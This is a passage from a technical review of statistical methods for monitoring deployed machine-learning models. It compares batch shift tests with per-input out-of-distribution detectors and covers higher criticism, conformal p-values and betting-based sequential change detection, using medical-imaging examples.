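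In the newest of these studies, the results depend just as strongly on the representation. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and brightness changes, and compared windows of 200 images. Across two classifiers, an MMD test raised an alarm in 97% of cases when applied to internal features and in 52% when applied to the classifiers' outputs. On unaltered windows, each test raised at most two false alarms in 30.

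The researchers also constructed changes that only one of the tests could detect. When they altered the features in directions that don't affect the output of the classifier's last layer, the feature test detected the change in all six trials and the output test in none. The feature test kept only 64 directions of variation, and it missed all six changes confined to the directions it had discarded.

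None of these four studies ran a per-input detector on the same shifts, so the claim that such a detector would miss changes in the patient mix rests on the arithmetic above and on Koch and colleagues' observation that no single image is atypical. Almansour and Tonguz ran both methods, but their aerial photographs came from entirely different collections, so their comparison doesn't test a change in the mix of familiar images.

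### Outliers without a detectable shift

The ten strange inputs among 10,000 present the opposite problem. Outliers can move the cumulative distribution of a score by at most their share of the batch, here 0.001. With *p* known exactly, the 5% threshold of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is about 1.36/√*n*, or 0.0136 for 10,000 inputs. The largest possible movement is less than a tenth of that. At the same rate of contamination, it reaches the threshold only when

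*n* ≈ (1.358 / 0.001)² ≈ 1.8 million.

If the operator has a reference set of the same size instead of exact knowledge of *p*, each set needs about 3.7 million inputs. With exact knowledge of *p*, the operator needs about 18,000 inputs at 1% contamination and about 180 at 10%. These figures are for the best case, in which every outlier scores beyond the whole normal range. Even with 10% of the data affected, the tests in *Failing Loudly* often needed much larger batches.

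The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic depends only on how many inputs lie on each side of a value, so it makes no difference how extreme the outliers are. A score just above the normal range counts as much as one a thousand times higher. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends the Anderson–Darling test for rare events because it is better than Kolmogorov–Smirnov at finding differences in the tails. Some other tests are built specifically for sparse outliers.

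Outliers move a batch average more when they are farther from the normal data, but a few outliers must be very far away to move it detectably. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the ten outliers score 6 on average, a one-sided 5% test of the batch average has only 15% power. If they averaged 60, the test would almost certainly detect them.

A per-input detector can easily catch outliers that score 6 on average. Suppose the operator has 9,999 calibration inputs and flags anything that scores higher than all of them. On average, this rule will flag about one of the 9,990 normal inputs in the batch. The highest calibration score will be about 3.9, and if the outliers' scores also have a standard deviation of 1, about 98% of them will exceed it. The operator would then receive about eleven flags, ten of them correct. If the outliers scored only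 3 on average, the same threshold would catch about two of the ten.

An outlier is easy to flag individually when its score is far beyond the scores of almost all normal inputs. Such an outlier may look ordinary to a person, and a detector can miss a strange-looking image if the score doesn't measure what makes it strange.

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tested a way to flag individual images that don't belong in a given model's workflow, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. Their method averages the features of the normal training images and flags a new image if its similarity to that average is more than three standard deviations from the mean similarity for normal images. It flagged 98.4% of X-rays that showed something other than a chest and 98.0% of CT images taken in the wrong plane. It flagged 85.4% of children's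 chest X-rays, which look more like the adult ones in the reference data.

These rates apply to single images, so they don't fall when outliers become rarer. If ten X-rays of other body parts reached a chest model among 10,000 chest X-rays, the method should still flag nine or ten of them. The number of false alarms is less certain. If the scores of normal inputs follow a bell curve, the three-standard-deviation rule flags 0.27% of them, or about 27 in this batch. But the match scores have an upper limit and need not follow such a curve, so an operator would have to measure the actual rate.

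The same kind of chart could not separate chest X-rays from other types of medical image when it used simpler features, such as the mean and spread of the brightness values.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing the two results side by side. It describes a simulation, in two British hospital trusts, of monitoring two commercial products that read chest X-rays. The per-image test flagged a small share of the examinations, mostly because of image-quality problems that staff could correct, while the rates at which the products reported most findings stayed stable after adjustment for age and sex.

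The researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the scores from the same images, so the procedure would flag somewhat under 10% of almost any collection. The share of flagged images is therefore not itself evidence of outliers. The useful evidence is what the flagged images had in common. The stability check used the products' outputs, not the images, and the results for the input images came from only one of the two trusts. The stability check therefore doesn't establish that a batch test on the images would have passed.

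### Rare but normal inputs

In the remaining case, neither a shift nor an outlier is present. Suppose again that patients with a metal implant make up 2% of the clinic's normal scans. The model classifies 95% of other scans correctly but only 60% of these. Its overall accuracy is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%,

which gives little hint of the problem. As long as implants stay at 2%, *p* = *q*. A batch test that reports no shift is right, and a larger batch would only confirm it.

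Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, propose a way to estimate how common such inputs are before deployment. The operator divides all possible inputs into states, such as combinations of activity, sensor position and movement intensity for a wearable device. Let P(*x*) be the probability of state *x* in normal use, and *N*ₙ(*x*) the number of times it occurs in a sample of *n*. For a required number of examples τ, the blind-spot mass is

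*B*ₙ(τ) = Σ P(*x*), summed over all states with *N*ₙ(*x*) < τ.

The next input may belong to a state with fewer than τ examples in the sample. For τ = 1, this means a state that the sample doesn't contain. The Good–Turing method, published in 1953, estimates the probability of this case as *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of states that occur exactly once and *n* is the number of inputs in the sample. The reasoning is that the single input from each of those states would have been new if it had arrived last. If 30 of 1,000 scans are the only ones of their kind, about 3% of future scans should belong to kinds not yet seen.

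Pal and colleagues point out that much of a system's normal traffic can have little support in the data even when a shift test correctly reports no shift and a detector flags few inputs. In records of 275 hospital admissions, with the first four characters of the main diagnosis code as the state, they put the blind-spot mass at 94.9% for τ = 5. They got the same figure for a finely divided set of movement recordings from wearable devices.

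Their published figures use each state's share of the sample as its probability, rather than the Good–Turing estimate, so a state that never occurred gets a probability of zero. The hospital figure means that 261 of the 275 admissions had a code that occurred fewer than five times. The other 14 admissions had at most two distinct codes among them.

The result also depends heavily on the chosen states. The blind-spot mass is zero if all inputs belong to one state, and 100% for any τ above 1 if each input is its own state. In another set of movement data, the blind-spot mass rose as finer distinctions increased the number of states from 14 to 44 and then to 78. Since a different division would have given a different number, the match between hospital and wearable data is weak support for Pal and colleagues' conclusion that such gaps are a general property of deployed systems. The choice of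 τ matters too. With activities as states, the 122 recordings of forward falls count as well supported at τ = 5 and as blind at τ = 150, a value the paper also uses.

A state with few examples isn't necessarily one on which the model fails. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into two parts, as in the implant calculation:

accuracy = (1 − *B*) × (accuracy on supported states) + *B* × (accuracy on blind states).

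The equation holds for any values, although the result is called a ceiling. A model that generalizes well from common states to rare ones may be equally accurate on both, so the operator has to measure accuracy on the rare states.

In Koch and colleagues' retinal images, a group's share of the images was only loosely related to the model's detection rate for that group. The model detected 50% of the cases that needed referral among Native American patients, who supplied 1% of the images, 79% among Indian patients, who supplied 5%, and 54% among White patients, who supplied 11%. The 50% figure is uncertain. If disease was as common among Native American patients as in the whole test set, the figure is based on about 37 images, and chance alone could shift it by 16 percentage points in either direction.

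A per-input detector can help when a rare group has high scores. It might flag the implant scans because the metal produces unusual features, and a radiologist could then read them without relying on the model. These flags are the detector's most useful ones for patients, even though they count statistically as false alarms.

The false alarm rate limits this benefit. If a detector flags a share α of normal inputs, and a group makes up a share π of those inputs, the detector can flag at most α/π of the group. At a 1% false alarm rate, it can catch at most half of the implant scans, even if they all score higher than every other scan. It could catch all of a group that makes up 0.1% of normal inputs. But if 95% of normal inputs really were in poorly supported states, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate could flag only about one in nineteen of them.

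The detector misses rare inputs that get ordinary scores, for example because the model is confidently wrong about them. To find these groups of inputs, the operator has to test the model on labeled examples, then collect more training data or send those cases to a person.

### Combining the two results

An operator who runs both methods should keep their results separate. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen et al., 2025) does this for a model that outlines structures on radiotherapy scans, reporting 93 single outliers, 16 shifts in the trend and one gradual drift over six months.

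The table gives the most likely explanations for each combination, apart from false alarms and missed detections. "Usual flags" means about as many flags as the false alarm rate predicts, with no exceptionally high scores.

| | Usual flags | Extra flags or exceptionally high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Batch test raises an alarm | The mix of familiar inputs has changed, as at the clinic, or many inputs have changed slightly. | An unfamiliar kind of input has become common, such as scans too poor to interpret. |
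| Batch test raises no alarm | Neither method has found a difference. Rare inputs with ordinary scores may still cause errors. | The batch contains a few outliers, or rare but normal inputs. Someone has to look at them to tell which. |

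## Can one method be built from the other?

An operator who already scores every input can turn the scores into a batch test by comparing their distributions, counting flagged inputs or combining p-values. These tests detect only shifts that change the scores. Using a batch test to identify individual outliers is harder. A batch alarm can lead the operator to inputs worth checking, but it seldom proves that any one of them is an outlier, and when the outliers are faint, no amount of extra data makes such proof possible.

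### Comparing score distributions

A detector's score reduces each input to one number, so the operator can run an ordinary batch test, such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov, on the scores. A permutation test keeps its false-alarm guarantee as long as neither set of inputs was used to train the score.

Dadalto and colleagues built a test for batch shift from 14 detectors of individual out-of-distribution inputs, using classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each image, they converted the 14 scores to p-values and merged these into one score, correcting for the detectors' tendency to agree. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compared the merged scores in a small window with those of 1,000 reference images. With windows of only three images, all of them shifted, the AUROC was 95.7% for photographs of new classes and 94.3% for familiar classes shown as cartoons, paintings or origami. The best single detector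 reached 95.5% and 92.2%, so merging helped little on the new classes. Its main benefit was reliability, since the single detectors' rankings varied widely between image collections.

Pooling can also waste evidence. The merged score had an AUROC of 93.0% on single photographs of new classes. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, averaging three of them would raise this to 99.5%, compared with 95.7% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Another merging rule, which kept only the smallest of the 14 p-values, scored 91.7% on single images but only 81.5% on windows of three. One likely reason is that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects differences in both directions, so three unusually ordinary images can also register as a shift.

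If a shift leaves the scores unchanged, no test on those scores can detect it. GradNorm, one of the 14 detectors, had an AUROC of 84.4% on single photographs of new classes. On windows of three cartoons or paintings, its AUROC was 49.7%, no better than guessing, even though the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary images to at most 36% on these. The clinic has the same problem if its detector gives diseased and healthy scans the same scores.

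### Counting flags

In a batch of *m* normal inputs, a detector with a false alarm rate of α flags *m*α on average. If it flags them independently, the count follows a binomial distribution with standard deviation √(*m*α(1 − α)). The operator raises an alarm for the batch when the count is improbably high. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the idea to a story in John Tukey's 1976 class notes. A young psychologist is proud of 11 significant results from 250 tests at the 5% level, and a senior colleague points out that chance would produce 12.5 on average.

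Whether the number of flagged inputs can reveal a few outliers depends heavily on the threshold. In the batch of ten outliers among 10,000 inputs, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate wrongly flags about 100 inputs, with a standard deviation of 10. Catching nine of the outliers adds only nine flags. A test at the 5% significance level raises an alarm at 118 or more flags, which such a batch reaches only 19% of the time.

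At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the operator expects one false flag, and four flags are enough for an alarm. If all ten outliers are still flagged, they stand out clearly, because only one normal batch in nine million would produce ten or more flags by chance.

Counting flagged inputs can reveal that a batch contains outliers even if the detector misses many of them. Suppose the scores of normal inputs and outliers follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, and a detector catches 90% of outliers at a 1% false alarm rate. Tightening the threshold to a 0.01% false alarm rate reduces the share of outliers caught to 46% but raises the power of the count from 19% to 87%. An operator who wants to know whether the batch contains outliers may therefore need a stricter threshold than one who wants to catch most of them.

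These calculations assume that the operator knows the false alarm rate exactly. If the operator instead estimates it from 10,000 calibration inputs, the threshold for a 0.01% rate is the highest calibration score. The batch then produces at least ten flags only if the ten highest of all 20,000 scores fall in it. If nothing has shifted, each of those scores has about an even chance of being in the batch, so the probability is roughly (½)¹⁰, or one in 1,000, compared with one in nine million when the rate is known exactly. Four or more flags have a probability of about 6%, so a test at the 5% level needs five.

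The operator seldom knows the best threshold in advance. Donoho and Jin's statistic, higher criticism, tries them all. For each α up to some limit, often ½, it computes

(number of flags − *m*α) / √(*m*α(1 − α)),

and takes the largest value. In the example, this excess averages 0.9 at α = 1% and 4.6 at α = 0.01%.

Trying many thresholds makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, so the cut-off has to be higher than for a single count. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated normal batches of 5,000 and found that 5% of them exceeded 4.73. One very small p-value often caused the high value. When they left out p-values below 1/*m*, the cut-off fell to 3.22. Both figures assume exact, independent p-values, so an operator with conformal p-values would have to simulate a new cut-off that allows for the calibration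 set.

### Combining p-values

Counting treats a score just above the threshold like one far beyond it. Fisher's method uses the size of every p-value. It computes

*F* = −2 Σ ln *p*ᵢ

over the inputs in the batch. For independent p-values from normal inputs, *F* follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*m* degrees of freedom, which has mean 2*m* and variance 4*m*. Three inputs with p-values of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 give *F* = 13.9. The combined p-value is 0.03, although none of the three is below 0.05.

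Conformal p-values are dependent because they share one calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that the contributions of any two normal inputs to *F* have a correlation of 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of calibration inputs. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the correlation is only about 0.001, but a batch of 3,000 contains about 4.5 million pairs, and their combined correlations quadruple the variance of *F*.

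In general, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + γ, where γ is the batch size divided by the calibration size. Bates and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test tends to

1 − Φ(1.645 / √(1 + γ)).

That is an average over calibration sets. An operator who works with a single unlucky set can have a much higher rate, as their formulas show for 1,000 calibration inputs:

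| Batch size | γ | Average false alarm rate | Rate exceeded by one calibration set in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.8% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 12.2% | 36% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 20.5% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 31.0% | 99% |

Larger batches make the problem worse because they measure the calibration set's peculiarities more precisely. The average rate approaches 50% as γ grows. The proof covers a broad class of tests that add up some function of the p-values, including a flag count, which adds 1 for each p-value below the threshold.

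Dividing *F* by √(1 + γ) seems an obvious repair, but it makes the test too conservative because it lowers the mean as well as the spread. Bates and colleagues' correction restores the mean. It raises an alarm when

[*F* + 2(√(1 + γ) − 1)*m*] / √(1 + γ)

reaches the usual chi-squared cut-off. For 3,000 inputs and 1,000 calibration inputs, *F* must then reach about 6,362 instead of 6,181. This brings the average false alarm rate back to 5%, but one calibration set in ten still gives a rate above 14%.

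An operator who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can use the calibration-conditional p-values described earlier. These p-values are independent once the calibration set is fixed. With δ = 10%, Fisher's usual cut-off therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level for at least 90% of calibration sets, though the test loses some power.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs no correction, so the operator can run it on the batch and raise an alarm if it flags any input. When every input is normal, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of an alarm. Bates and colleagues proved that the false discovery rate stays within α, so the batch's false alarm rate does too. Another option is a permutation test that shuffles the calibration inputs with the batch and recomputes the statistic each time, which accounts for random variation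 in both sets.

Even with exact p-values, Fisher's method is a poor choice for rare outliers. In the bell-curve example, the ten outliers add about 165 to *F*, but the normal inputs give *F* a standard deviation of 200. The power is about 20%, similar to that of counting flags at the 1% level. Donoho and Jin prove more generally that Fisher's method cannot separate contaminated batches from normal ones, even as the batches grow, when there are fewer than about √*m* outliers and their average score is no higher than the top normal scores.

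### Tracing an alarm to inputs

After an alarm, the operator usually wants to see some of the inputs that caused it. When the classifier test raises an alarm, Rabanser and colleagues show the operator the held-out inputs that the classifier assigns most confidently to the new data. This is how they found the slanted sixes in MNIST. They also looked for inputs whose removal would raise the p-value sharply, but describe the results as unremarkable.

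The inputs at the top of the ranking are examples of the shift, but they may all be normal. The best possible classifier ranks inputs by the ratio *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), which measures how much more common an input has become, so an input can rank high even if it also occurred before the shift. At the clinic, the scans showing disease rank highest, but nothing in the images distinguishes the extra patients from those who would have come anyway.

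Some inputs rank highest even when nothing has shifted, so the ranking is useful only after the test has raised an alarm. To test a single input, the operator can use the classifier's output as a score and compute a conformal p-value from held-out reference inputs. These p-values are valid for batch inputs that the classifier wasn't trained on. At the clinic, diseased scans make up a tenth of the calibration set and share the highest scores, so a diseased scan typically gets a p-value of about 0.1. A per-input test at the 5% level would therefore normally flag none of the scans, even when there are enough of them for the classifier to detect the shift.

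Ranking is less promising for rare outliers. Rabanser and colleagues train the classifier on half of the data. In the batch with ten outliers, that half contains about five outliers among 5,000 inputs, so the classifier has very little to learn from. Ranking is most useful when the shift affects many inputs in a similar way.

### Scores that borrow the batch

Some detectors use the rest of the batch to score each input. Song, Song and Ermon (2019) do this with batch normalization, a feature of many neural networks, in the unfinished preprint *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*. A batch-normalization layer subtracts a mean from its inputs and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current batch, but in later use it normally takes them from the training data as a whole.

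Switching back to training mode hardly affected the likelihood of normal images but sharply lowered that of shifted batches. Likelihood was measured in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.48 bits for new CIFAR-10 images in ordinary use and 3.51 in training mode. For images of house numbers, the figure rose from 2.44 to 11.10, so they went from having a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images to having a lower one.

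A simplified example in the preprint shows why. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data and 0.29 in a new batch. Training mode stretches the new values by a factor of about 3.5 to bring their standard deviation back to 1. The stretched values no longer fit the relationship with the other features that the model learned, and the average log-likelihood falls from −1.92 to −2.38.

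To score one image, the method places it in a normalization batch with other test images and some reference images. It computes the image's likelihood twice, with test images making up 10% of the batch and then 90%. It then ranks the difference between the two likelihoods among the same differences for training images. For a model trained on pictures of clothing, this raised the AUROC for detecting handwritten Japanese characters from 0.47 to 1.00. The method's lowest AUROC in the main experiments was 0.89, for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ImageNet images.

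In those experiments, each normalization batch contained test images from only one collection, so outliers were never mixed with normal images. A normal photograph in a batch of house numbers would also go through the distorted normalization, and might get a high score because of the other images in the batch. Its score would no longer be exchangeable with those of reference images in all-normal batches, so a threshold based on the reference images would not control false alarms.

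A single outlier among normal images poses the opposite problem because it barely changes the batch's mean and standard deviation, so training mode has little effect on its likelihood. The researchers report that the method still works when test images make up only 15% of the normalization batch, and conclude that it can reliably detect a small portion of outliers. But 15% is 150 times the share of outliers in the batch with ten outliers. Although the method gives each input its own score, much of the evidence in that score comes from the batch.

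### Detecting outliers without identifying them

For sparse, weak outliers, a batch test can establish that some are present even when nobody can tell which inputs they are. Donoho and Jin study this with a simple model. Normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow one with mean μ and the same width. In a batch of *m* inputs, they let the contamination fraction β shrink and μ grow slowly as *m* increases:

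β = *m*^(−*a*), μ = √(2*r* ln *m*).

A larger *a* means rarer outliers, and a larger *r* means stronger ones. The detection boundary, which Donoho and Jin take from earlier work by Ingster and Jin, is

- ρ(*a*) = *a* − ½ for ½ < *a* ≤ ¾,
- ρ(*a*) = (1 − √(1 − *a*))² for ¾ < *a* < 1.

If *r* is above ρ(*a*), the best test's false alarm and missed detection rates both tend to zero as the batch grows. If *r* is below ρ(*a*), the two rates add up to nearly 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. Higher criticism succeeds whenever *r* is above ρ(*a*), and it doesn't require the value of *a* or *r*.

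Identification requires stronger outliers. In their diagram of the problem, Donoho and Jin mark a smaller region where it is also possible to pick out individual outliers. For rules that flag scores above a cut-off, the limit follows from the tail probabilities in the 2004 paper. A cut-off of √(2*c* ln *m*) lets through roughly *m*^(1−*c*) normal inputs, while the batch contains *m*^(1−*a*) outliers. To keep false flags rarer than outliers, *c* must be greater than *a*. To catch most of the outliers, the cut-off must lie below μ, so *c* must be less than *r*. Both are possible only if *r* > *a*, which is the same as

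μ > √(2 ln(1/β)).

No rule can avoid this within the model, because the scores are independent. Once μ and β are known, the scores of other inputs contain no information about whether a given input is an outlier.

Ten outliers in 10,000 inputs correspond to *a* = ¾, which puts the detection boundary at μ = 2.15 and the identification threshold at μ = 3.72. With 100 outliers in 100,000 inputs, the detection boundary falls to 1.52, but the identification threshold stays at 3.72 because it depends only on the contamination fraction.

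Between the two limits, an operator may still be able to identify a few of the most extreme outliers, but close to the detection boundary, they may not be able to identify any. For *a* below ¾, Donoho and Jin prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs stronger outliers than higher criticism does to detect anything. With 100 outliers in 100,000 inputs, the boundary is μ = 1.76 for Benjamini–Hochberg and 1.52 for higher criticism.

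These limits apply as batches grow indefinitely, and detection in real batches can be much worse than they suggest. With ten outliers in 10,000 inputs and μ = 3, which is well above the detection boundary, counting flags at the 0.01% level has a power of only 44%. Donoho and Jin warn that detection near the boundary can require an enormous number of inputs. In one of their cases above the boundary, even with ten billion inputs, the expected excess at the best cut-off was still below the typical maximum for normal data.

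A larger simulation shows the gap between detection and identification more clearly. Donoho and Jin generated batches of a million scores, each with about 1,000 outliers at μ = 2. In 100 runs, the higher criticism values were well separated from those of normal batches. But no cut-off would identify many of the outliers reliably, as the expected numbers show:

| Cut-off | Normal inputs flagged | Outliers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
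|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,727 | 500 | 2% |
| 3 | 1,349 | 159 | 11% |
| 4 | 32 | 23 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 82% |

At a cut-off of 3, the excess of flags is 4.3 standard deviations, which is enough for an alarm, but eight or nine flags in ten are wrong. At a cut-off of 5, most flags are right, but they include only one or two of the 1,000 outliers. A larger batch with the same contamination fraction would make the alarm more certain but would not change the last column. To identify more of the outliers, the operator needs a score that separates them better or another way to examine the flagged inputs.

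## What changes when monitoring never stops?

A batch test with a 5% false alarm rate may seem cautious, but an operator who runs it every day should expect false alarms. If nothing shifts and the daily results are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in thirty days is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

If a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and its results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ninety days is 99%, even when the data never shifts. In practice, daily tests usually share one reference set, so their results aren't quite independent. An unrepresentative reference set can cause false alarms for days in a row, while a more typical one causes fewer than expected.

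A per-input detector with a 1% false alarm rate raises about 10,000 false flags when it checks a million normal inputs a day. The rate stays the same, but the total reaches about 300,000 after thirty days.

### Different costs, different remedies

After a batch alarm, a team may investigate the whole system, retrain the model or take it out of service. Even one false alarm is disruptive, so the operator wants to limit the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life. One way is to divide the 5% among the daily tests, which gives each test in a thirty-day trial a cut-off of 0.17%. If the monitor has no end date, the cut-offs must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay at 5%, for example 5%/(*t*(*t* + 1)) on day *t*. On day 365 that cut-off is about 4 in 10 million, and the sensor test that needed 69 readings at the 5% level needs 373 for the same power.

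A flag on one input usually leads only to a quick review, and people expect some flags to be false. The limit is the reviewers' time. If a million inputs arrive each day and reviewers can check 500, the false alarm rate can be at most 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration inputs.

Alternatively, the operator can limit the false discovery rate in each day's batch. Suppose the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flags 1,000 inputs a day, and about 100 of them are normal. After thirty days, the operator has 30,000 flags to review, and about 3,000 are false, which is still 10%. But if the calibration set is unrepresentative, it causes the same error every day, and more days of monitoring don't average it out.

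### Testing by betting

Dividing the 5% among the days wastes evidence. A weak shift may produce a p-value of 0.03 every day for a month without ever passing the shrinking cut-offs. Testing by betting carries the evidence from one input to the next. It imagines a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis that nothing has shifted:

1. Before each input arrives, the gambler chooses a bet, which assigns a factor of zero or more to every possible p-value. The choice may depend on all earlier inputs.
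2. The bet must be fair. If nothing has shifted, the factor has to average 1.
3. The input arrives, and the gambler multiplies the wealth by the factor for its p-value.
4. If the wealth reaches 1/α, the monitor raises an alarm.

For example, the factor could be 2(1 − *p*), which is high when the p-value is low. The p-values of normal inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so this factor averages 1. With α = 5%, the alarm comes at a wealth of 20. In this run, the shift begins with input 4:

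| Input | p-value | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 2.13 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 4.18 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 7.11 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 1.84 | 13.08 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 25.12 |

The monitor raises an alarm at the sixth shifted input, although a per-input detector at the 1% level would have flagged none of them.

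If nothing has shifted, the gambler's expected wealth after the next input equals the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is a martingale. By Ville's inequality (1939), a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α.

To see why, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Because the gambler can't go into debt, the average final wealth is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average under that condition, so the average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1. The probability therefore can't exceed 1/20, or 5%.

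The operator may check the wealth after every input and stop at any time, even because the wealth looks high. This isn't valid with an ordinary p-value, whose guarantee holds only when the batch size is fixed in advance.

### A stream of p-values as a batch test

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) place such bets on conformal p-values. The method computes each p-value by ranking the new score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the inputs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bets are fair. The resulting wealth process is called a conformal test martingale. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) traces the first attempt to detect changes this way to a 2005 paper by Ho.

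The gambler doesn't know in advance whether a shift will raise or lower the scores. The Simple Jumper, the strategy in Vovk and colleagues, therefore splits the wealth into three parts. The gambler uses one part to bet on low p-values and another to bet on high p-values, and doesn't bet with the third. Before each new bet, the gambler pools 1% of the wealth and divides it equally among the parts.

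The researchers tested the method on a stream that switched from white wines to red. They set the threshold at 100, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. When the score was a wine's distance from the nearest training example, the median alarm came at the 29th red wine. A per-input detector could use the same score. Scores based on prediction errors, which need labels, led to median delays of 55 to 720 wines.

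Because the alarm concerns the whole stream, the same method can also detect the change at the clinic. Suppose every diseased scan scores higher than every healthy one, so that a p-value below 0.1 means disease. A gambler who expects the disease rate to double can multiply the wealth by 2 for each diseased scan and by 8/9 for each healthy one. At the old rate the average factor is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

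so the bet is fair. At the new rate, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) ≈ 0.044

per scan, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 70 scans. That is close to the 69 scans that the one-off test needed for 80% power, even though the gambler can check after every scan. A gambler who didn't know the size of the change would need more.

Correlated inputs invalidate this guarantee too. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new inputs within batches of reasonable size, so that irrelevant patterns in their order don't cause alarms.

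### Ever, or on average?

Ville's inequality limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm. Many monitors instead guarantee an average run length, which is the average number of inputs before a false alarm when nothing has shifted. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, explain that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, because any chance of never raising one would make the average infinite.

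A monitor can also have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. A monitor that raises an alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 days, has an average run length of about 1,000 days. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues with a target average of a million inputs, the average run lasted 1.125 million inputs, but a quarter of the runs ended before about 320,000. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's own monitors also limit early false alarms. With a target average of γ inputs, the probability of a false alarm within the first *m* inputs is at most *m*/γ.

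An operator might accept a guarantee that makes a false alarm certain because the stricter guarantee can delay the detection of late shifts. With the bet 2(1 − *p*), a typical normal input reduces the wealth by about a quarter. Starting from a wealth of 1, five shifted inputs like those in the table are enough for an alarm, but after 100 normal inputs it takes about 55. The average wealth stays at 1 only because the wealth grows enormously in a few extremely rare runs. Even with the Simple Jumper's milder bets, the median wealth after a million normal inputs was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰.

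The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure avoids most of this loss by giving the gambler a new unit of wealth before every input:

new total = (old total + 1) × factor.

In the run above, the total passes 20 at input 6 instead of input 9. But a threshold of 20 now guarantees only that the average run length before a false alarm is at least 20 inputs. CUSUM, a related procedure, uses only the most successful starting point instead of summing over all of them. Operators can also limit the probability of a false alarm over a planned lifetime. Vovk and colleagues found by simulation that a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 keeps this probability below 1% for a million inputs.

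*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) restarts the betting without adding wealth, by dividing the initial unit among all possible starting times. The limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm therefore still holds. On a stream of photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new monitor had a median detection delay of 51 images with 1,000 reference images, compared with 245 for an earlier betting monitor. In a simulation, the earlier monitor's delay grew from 24 inputs for an immediate shift to 216 for a shift after 4,000 normal inputs.

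Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, its worst detection delays must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the normal period before the shift, even if it knows the distributions before and after the shift. An average-run-length guarantee does not require this growth in delay.

The shortest possible delay then depends on the target average run length, γ. For large targets, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas put it at about ln γ / *D*, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average growth in log wealth per input for a gambler who knows both distributions. At the clinic *D* is 0.044, so the shortest delay is roughly 207 scans for a target of 10,000 scans and 311 for a target of a million.

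### Window length and the reference set

Many monitors run a batch test on one window after another. A short window reacts sooner if the shift is large enough to show in a few inputs. *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning* (2022) measured the delay on data from a cooling fan:

| Window size | Sudden change | Gradual change | Old pattern returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 161 | 22 |
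| 50 | 60 | 157 | 62 |
| 150 | 160 | 257 | Not detected |

The longest window missed the temporary change, which may be acceptable to an operator who doesn't want an alarm for every brief disturbance.

A window that is too short can also delay detection. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) compared a fixed window of 25 records with one that adapted its length to the variety in the data. The fixed window had a mean delay of 110, against 28 for the adaptive one, and was much less accurate. Small windows may also miss gradual changes, according to the review *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026).

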